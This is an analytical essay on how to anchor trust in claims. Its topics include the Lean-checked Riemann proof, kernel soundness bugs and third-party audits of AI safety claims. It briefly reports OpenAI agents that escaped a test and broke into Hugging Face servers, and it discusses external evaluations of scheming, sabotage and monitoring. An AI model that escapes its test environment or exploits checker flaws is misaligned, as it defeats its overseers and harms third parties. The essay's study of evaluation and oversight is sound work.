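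Some outcomes are much harder to achieve by luck than others. If 1,000 people each guess the answers to ten yes/no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. If each question has ten possible answers, that chance is about one in ten million. Goldman's examples are choosing one medicine from tens of thousands and finding a series of steps that lands a spacecraft on the Moon.

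A few experts who have proved themselves this way can help a novice identify many others. Goldman argues that people trained by these experts probably have similar abilities, and that the experts can serve as meta-experts, judging the expertise of people they did not train. But a novice often can't check anyone's record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

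### How long a record has to be

It takes about 300 questions answered without an error to show with 95% confidence that a source's error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of answering n questions without an error would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. If the source makes one error, the number of questions needed rises to 473. In general, after n answers without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n.

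Judgments about rare disasters cannot be anchored this way. Showing that fewer than one release in 10,000 causes a disaster would take about 30,000 releases without a disaster. Twenty safe releases rule out only rates above 14%. These figures also assume that the releases are alike, but each new AI model is usually more capable than the last. Counting near misses would provide more data, but somebody would have to judge how often a near miss turns into a disaster.

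### When everyone follows the best record

Even complete and accurate records can mislead a community that relies on them too early. Huang's *Track Records* simulates scientists who each toss a coin once per round and try to estimate how often it lands heads. Some handle evidence better than others, and all can see how well everyone has predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists rank one another by these records but learn only from their own tosses. In the other, most also move their beliefs towards those of the scientists with the best records.

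Following the best records lowered the community's average accuracy and made a scientist's standing a much poorer guide to who was right. In the early rounds, some scientists have good records because they were lucky, and their mistakes spread. Everyone's beliefs then become so similar that further tosses can hardly show whose are more accurate. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist says 70% while another says 72%. Even if both predicted the same tosses, it would take about 8,400 tosses before the gap between their scores was twice its standard error.

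Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until round 51 before listening to one another, and less when half of them chose their advisers at random. Huang doubts that either remedy is practical, because data can be expensive and each scientist does better by following whoever has the best record. Huang also discusses a more hopeful result from a model by Bruner and Holman, in which agents slowly learn whom to consult and see only the results of those they have consulted.

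A single coin is a very simple stand-in for science, so the model shows only that this failure is possible. The failure could also affect AI models if developers trained new ones on the answers of whichever model led an early ranking.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Formal proof gives mathematics an anchor that does not require waiting. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

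The most famous case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's AI, Claude. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read them all.

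Most of the public heard about the proof from the press, and readers could get quite different impressions of the evidence depending on which article they saw. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026), published at 20:00 UTC on the day of the release, warned that nobody had independently verified the claim. The warning was already slightly out of date, because an independent program had accepted the whole proof at 19:05, according to a log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Early the next day, Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) still called it a claim. Later that day, the Guardian reported that "Experts say the claim checks out", as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean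 Communities* (2026).

The experts had not read the 17 million lines either. Mathematicians relied on people who knew how to check Lean code, and those people relied on programs that check proofs. The main one is Lean's kernel, and Lean's users treat a proof as correct only after the kernel accepts it. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, no matter how capable the proof's author is.

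On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria from a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the proof, so nobody could have chosen the criteria to suit the proof.

1. **The formal statement is correct.** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in print 16 months earlier.
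2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** A file could give the name "Riemann hypothesis" to an easier theorem. The community therefore put the real statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched it.
4. **The proof is valid.** The kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. They worked from an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere.

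Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check run on University of Waterloo computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Both the kernel and nanoda, a checker written in another programming language, accepted the proof. The check also covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which the joint statement did not certify. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Rubinstein reported the next day that six kernels had accepted it.

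Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose AI had found the proof. They used it to run public programs on public files, and other people obtained the same results. The connection to that company would be a serious weakness if they had asked Claude for its opinion instead. Anyone with 64 processor threads and about 50 GB of memory can follow Sutherland's instructions to repeat the fastest check in under four minutes. Few members of the public own such a machine, but many universities do.

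### What people still have to judge

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the faulty version as well-formed, but it is false, so anyone who tried to prove it would fail and probably notice the mistake. A slip that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed.

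The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is one line built on definitions that experts had already vetted. The company Axiom Math has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the statement it proves depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. When the Xena post was written, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. According to the post, by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

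Sometimes the code released with a paper does not state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. The main theorem was missing from the code for about 38 of these, and OpenAI had not claimed that it was there. The code for one paper, on an algebra problem open since 1960, contained only a corollary.

Lean's acceptance of a proof also doesn't show that the version written in ordinary language is right. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't match its Lean version. If the formal statement is right, this mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does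 matter to someone trying to learn the argument from the written proof.

A checker also does not help anyone understand a proof. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof is already 265 pages long, yet it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, which this one has not done. This is a reason for mathematicians to keep working on the proof, but it does not make the Riemann hypothesis less likely to be true.

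### Can the checker be wrong?

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous mathematical problem, published by Ramana Kumar. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed an outdated version of the checker nanoda, which had a different bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the kernel bug was reported.

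Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) used the case to question the value of independent checkers. Its author knew of no instance in which one had caught an unsound proof that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura replied that the false proof had needed two separate bugs, and that nanoda had caught all the other kernel mistakes that an AI specialised in cybersecurity then found. That is good evidence for using several checkers, provided they are up to date. However, those mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that anyone had believed.

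The episode also shows that the capability gap can affect a proof checker, because a more capable AI is better at finding where a checker is unsound, though no better at making a sound checker accept a false proof. Lean (2026) lists three more soundness problems that AI testing uncovered and developers fixed in the September release. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to.

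The developers responded by proving that a checker is sound. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked this proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). This is partly circular, but a bug in the official kernel would matter only if con-leche's proof happened to depend on it. Con-leche could also fail because of a fault in the software that compiles or runs it, so Breitner made a second version in a different programming language.

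The last assumption is that set theory is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites a proof that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals (a kind of very large infinite number) is consistent. Mathematicians cannot prove the consistency of this extended theory from weaker assumptions. They accept it largely because long use has produced no contradiction, so trust in even this anchor depends partly on a track record.

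### Experiments that others repeat

Most claims about the world cannot be proved the way theorems can, and a single outcome may have several causes. An experiment isolates one possible cause by comparing cases that differ in only one respect, and a second team can check the result by repeating the experiment. An outsider who could not have designed the experiment can often see whether the two results agree.

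Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and their experiments confirm 80% of the true ideas and 5% of the false ones. They will confirm 80 true ideas and 45 false ones, so a confirmed idea has a 64% chance of being true. If a second team independently repeats all 125 successful experiments with the same error rates, an idea that both teams confirm has a 97% chance of being true. But if a flaw shared by both teams produced all 45 false results, the second team will confirm every one of them, and the chance will fall from 64% to 59%.

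Unpublished failures are another problem. If twenty teams test the same false idea with a 5% error rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to confirm it, and readers may hear only from that team. Huang suggests that something similar contributed to psychology's replication crisis. Journals favoured striking results, such as those on priming (the influence of subtle cues on behaviour). These findings quickly shaped later research, though many could not be repeated.

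It also matters who pays for the second experiment. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

An AI evaluator can easily repeat a test, but reusing the same questions and automated judge will reproduce their faults. In a better replication, a second evaluator tests the same claim with new questions and a different grading method, and publishes the result whatever it is. Some claims can't be tested by experiment, because nobody can compare copies of the world where a model was released with copies where it wasn't.

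### Finding experts on a cognitive island

Nguyen allows that advice can still be useful on cognitive islands, where outsiders have no test of expertise. People can use their own judgment to look for better judges, but he warns of "runaway echo chambers", in which people with poor judgment choose poor advisers, who make their judgment worse.

The formula for calibration given earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose one moral adviser is right on 80% of yes/no questions and another on 20% (the figures are invented, and the example assumes that moral questions have right answers). A man who is right 60% of the time will agree with the better adviser on 56% of questions and with the worse one on 44%, so he will improve if he follows the adviser he agrees with more. If he is right only 40% of the time, the percentages are reversed, and following that rule will make him worse. In both cases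 he agrees with his chosen adviser on 56% of questions, so he can't tell from the level of agreement whether he has chosen the better one.

Nguyen advises favouring people whose arguments change one's mind after careful thought. This helps a little, but only if careful thought tends to lead towards the truth. An AI model that has learned which arguments people find convincing could pass Nguyen's test without being wise.

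Indirect tests through neighbouring fields are more dependable, but they cover only part of an expert's skill. David Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who tasted a barrel of wine. Both called it good, but one detected a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Onlookers laughed at them until they emptied the barrel and found a key on a leather strap at the bottom. The key proved that both men had sensitive palates, but not that they were right to call the wine good. Likewise, an outsider can check whether a moral adviser has the facts right and applies the same rule to similar cases. These checks can rule out an adviser who fails them, but one who passes may still have bad values.

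### Matching a claim to an anchor

1. **Write down what would show that the claim is false, and when.** If nobody can name anything, no outcome or experiment can anchor it.
2. **Split the claim into parts that need different anchors.** "This model gives good medical advice" includes claims about medical facts, about what happens to patients, and about which risks are worth taking.
3. **For a mathematical part, get a formal proof.** Have people who did not write the proof read the formal statement and its definitions, then run at least two up-to-date checkers. The same can be done for software if someone can state exactly what the program should do.
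4. **For an effect that recurs, look for a repeated experiment.** Find out whether the second team had different methods and funding, and whether it would have published a failure.
5. **For a result that will appear soon, wait and look.** Compare it with what happens when nobody acts on the advice.
6. **For anything later, use the source's record on similar questions.** Include every answer it gave, and don't choose between sources until the record is long enough to separate them.
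7. **Count the links between the anchor and the person relying on it.** Prefer an anchor that someone she already trusts can check directly.
8. **List the parts that have no anchor.** Say whose judgment they rest on.

Three kinds of claim usually have something on that last list. Long-range forecasts can be checked only when it is too late to use the result, and success at forecasting next year is weak evidence of success at forecasting the next twenty years. A safety claim is a prediction that something will not happen, and checkers have no formal definition of "safe" to use, though parts of the claim can have good anchors. Value judgments include a part that no observation can settle. When a decision depends on claims like these, it is better to choose an option that people can reverse if the claims prove wrong.

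## Auditing a whole chain: the claim that an AI model is safe to release

A claim that an AI model is safe to release has no single anchor, so anyone deciding whether to trust the claim has to examine each link. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a useful example because METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed two of the company's arguments about it and published its objections.

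Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's tests and their results. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for particular conclusions. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its Risk Report that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. A separate report dealt with sabotage by Opus 4.6. Both claims are much narrower than the claim that a model is safe, since neither covers bad medical advice, for example.

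### From the public claim to the tests

The table follows the R&D claim from the news to the evidence behind it.

| Party | What it vouches for | What it can see | Who pays | Who can edit or delay its report | How an error would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News outlet | That Anthropic and METR reached these verdicts | Published documents | Readers and advertisers | Its editors | A reader compares the article with the reports |
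| Anthropic, in its system card and risk report | That the risk is very low | The model, its training and the staff who use it | Customers and investors | Anthropic | An outside review, a leak or an accident |
| METR, as reviewer | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | The report and some unpublished material | Donors | METR, though Anthropic can ask for redactions | Another evaluator repeats the review |
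| Anthropic's staff, in a survey | What the model can do in their work | Their own use of the model | Anthropic | Anthropic, which summarises the answers | Somebody recounts the answers |
| METR, as tester | Which tasks the model can complete | The model's work on those tasks | Donors | METR | Other tests or ordinary use give a different result |

According to METR's website, the companies it assesses have given it access and tokens, which amount to free use of their models. METR uses these for evaluations, research and engineering.

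In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the material for that review included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR used this material again to review the R&D claim.

In that second review, published on 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate that research.

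Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that emerged after the release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields.

METR agreed with Anthropic, but the evidence that convinced METR came too late for anyone deciding in February whether to trust the release. Part of that evidence was that three months had passed without a reported problem. A newspaper could accurately report the agreement, but its readers would probably assume that Anthropic's evidence had convinced METR.

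METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original. This is good practice because it lets readers see what was wrong with the report before the evaluator's comments improved it.

### A public version and a private one

The public version of Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, left out information that was in the private version. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. The private version was less certain, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor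 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed their early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later.

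On the same day, METR published its own study of how fast Anthropic was progressing, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of METR's team thought the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR reported that Anthropic let it state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

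With this much redacted, the public has to take METR's word for its conclusions. But METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions to treat with more caution.

### What evaluators can now see and publish

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and too narrow, because many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.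 Apollo says testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

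METR's study of Anthropic's progress, which began in August, gives an idea of the resources involved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews. It accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

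OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring.
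- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, to see how well they detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The evaluators publish their own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms in more detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal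 limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such rights an essential part of the agreement.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

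Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the scope of Apollo's work. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that other researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

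Whoever is right about the agreement, restricting what evaluators may examine can do more damage than redacting their report. Evaluators can still give an honest verdict based on evidence the company removes from the report, but not on evidence they were never allowed to see.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on what its employees are willing to tell them. About two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

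OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI told Fortune magazine that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that OpenAI verbally cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang was told the reason was access to an executive's email, but said that OpenAI had granted it for recruiting and that the IT department had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of an OpenAI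 model to the press. In a joint letter, they said they feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside evaluators, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. OpenAI has continued to work with METR, signing a new agreement the following month. But an employee who has seen a colleague dismissed after dealing with an evaluator may say less in an interview, whatever the reason for the dismissal. Access agreements should therefore state what employees may tell an evaluator and protect those who follow the rules.

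### Who evaluates the evaluators?

Anthropic says that evaluators need to be experts in testing advanced models and to be independent, which includes not holding shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic also decides which evaluators meet these criteria.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No." METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the legal independence test for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

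METR's published reviews are some evidence against the first charge, because they criticise Anthropic's reasoning and report a miscount that embarrassed the company. But METR accepted the company's main conclusion each time. Having to say that a valuable model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of its independence. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, since METR can publish an objection but cannot stop a release.

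The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed grading audits by how much assurance they provide, using four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest level is an audit over a limited period, while the highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The public could learn from such a grade how thorough the evaluator was able to be, but not how competent the evaluator was.

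Another proposal is for governments to approve the evaluators. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. By contrast, The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a bill Anthropic circulated in the US Congress would not require evaluators to hold a licence. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

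Supporters of licensing can argue that the public cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, and that a developer free to hire anyone may prefer the lenient one, as banks did with credit ratings. A regulator could also withdraw a licence after poor work. Opponents can reply that only a few organisations can do this work, so licensing might exclude newcomers and leave developers with even less choice. Evaluation methods are also changing quickly, so fixed rules could reward evaluators for following an outdated procedure.

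Licensing also continues the regress, because someone has to judge whether the licensing body can recognise a good evaluator. DigiNotar had passed its audits before the break-in. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly thinks that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

A licence for evaluators would be most informative if applicants had to find faults that the licensing body had planted in a model. Without such a test, it would mostly certify that their paperwork was in order and that they were independent. Assurance levels seem easier to introduce first, because anyone can check much of a grade by comparing it with the evaluator's contract.

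### Calculating the reliability of the whole chain

The calculation below uses a simpler chain than the one for Opus 4.6. An outside evaluator runs a test before release, the developer summarises the result in its system card, and a news outlet reports the summary. Such assessments are common. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists one for the system card of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, covering deception, scheming and sabotage.

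All the rates are invented. The last three rows show how often each party relays a favourable verdict and how often it changes an unfavourable verdict to a favourable one.

| Link | Passes a true claim or favourable verdict | Passes a false claim or unfavourable verdict | Discriminating power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 95% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Evaluator | 95% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Developer | 99% | 15% | 0.84 |
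| News outlet | 98% | 5% | 0.93 |

The whole chain's discriminating power is

0.65 × 0.85 × 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.43.

The public would hear 90% of safe models and 47% of unsafe ones described as safe. A reader who thought a model was 50% likely to be safe should therefore raise her estimate to 66% after reading a favourable article. If she had started at 95%, her estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe should fall from 5% to 2.7%.

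Each row of the next table changes one thing, except the row that combines two improvements. "Halve" means halving the rate in the third column of the table above.

| Change | Safe models reported safe | Unsafe models reported safe | Reader's confidence, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 47% | 66% |
| Halve the news outlet's rate | 90% | 45% | 66% |
| Halve the evaluator's rate | 90% | 44% | 67% |
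| Halve the developer's rate | 89% | 42% | 68% |
| Halve the test's rate | 90% | 37% | 71% |
| Reader goes straight to the evaluator's report | 91% | 36% | 72% |
| Better test and direct reading | 91% | 23% | 80% |
| Evaluator can examine only half of the places where a fault could be | 90% | 70% | 56% |

Of the four links, the test matters most because it has the lowest discriminating power. Without a better test, the reader's confidence could not rise above 76% even if the evaluator, developer and news outlet never made a mistake. Reading the evaluator's own report removes two links, so it helps slightly more than halving the test's rate and takes far less effort. Reading it is useful even if the developer has redacted the evidence, as long as the report states the evaluator's verdict accurately.

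The last row shows the effect of a narrow scope. If the test catches 70% of faults where the evaluator can look, but half of all faults are elsewhere, it catches only 35% of all faults. The reader then learns very little from a favourable verdict. If Apollo's description of its access is right, widening the scope could help more than any change in how OpenAI handles the report.

These results depend on the invented rates. If the test passed only 5% of unsafe models instead of 30%, the reader's confidence would start at 75%, and halving the test's rate to 2.5% would raise it only to 76%. Halving the developer's rate would raise it to 79%, and reading the evaluator's report directly would raise it to 86%. Reading the report is the best single change in both cases, but the second-best depends on how good the test is.

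### The rates nobody has measured

Nobody has measured any of the four pairs of rates for real decisions to release advanced AI models. We do not know how often safety tests pass a dangerous model, how often evaluators accept a weak argument, or how often system cards and news articles make a verdict sound better than it was. The reviews of Anthropic's reports provide a few detailed cases, too few to estimate a rate. The pollution audits in Gujarat show that such rates can be measured, but the rates found there are not evidence about AI evaluators.

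Researchers could start some of this work now by comparing a few hundred news articles and system cards with the evaluators' reports and counting the qualifications that were left out. They could also give reviewers risk reports with errors added, such as a miscounted survey answer, and record how many they find. METR's website lists studies that tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents. Studies like these could help measure how often this type of safeguard misses a problem.

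Measuring the test's false-pass rate is harder, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous. Researchers could plant faults in some models, mix them with models that have no planted fault, and ask evaluators who don't know about the planted faults to judge whether each model is safe. If evaluators passed 9 of 30 faulty models, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, in which case the false-pass rate for accidental faults would be higher.
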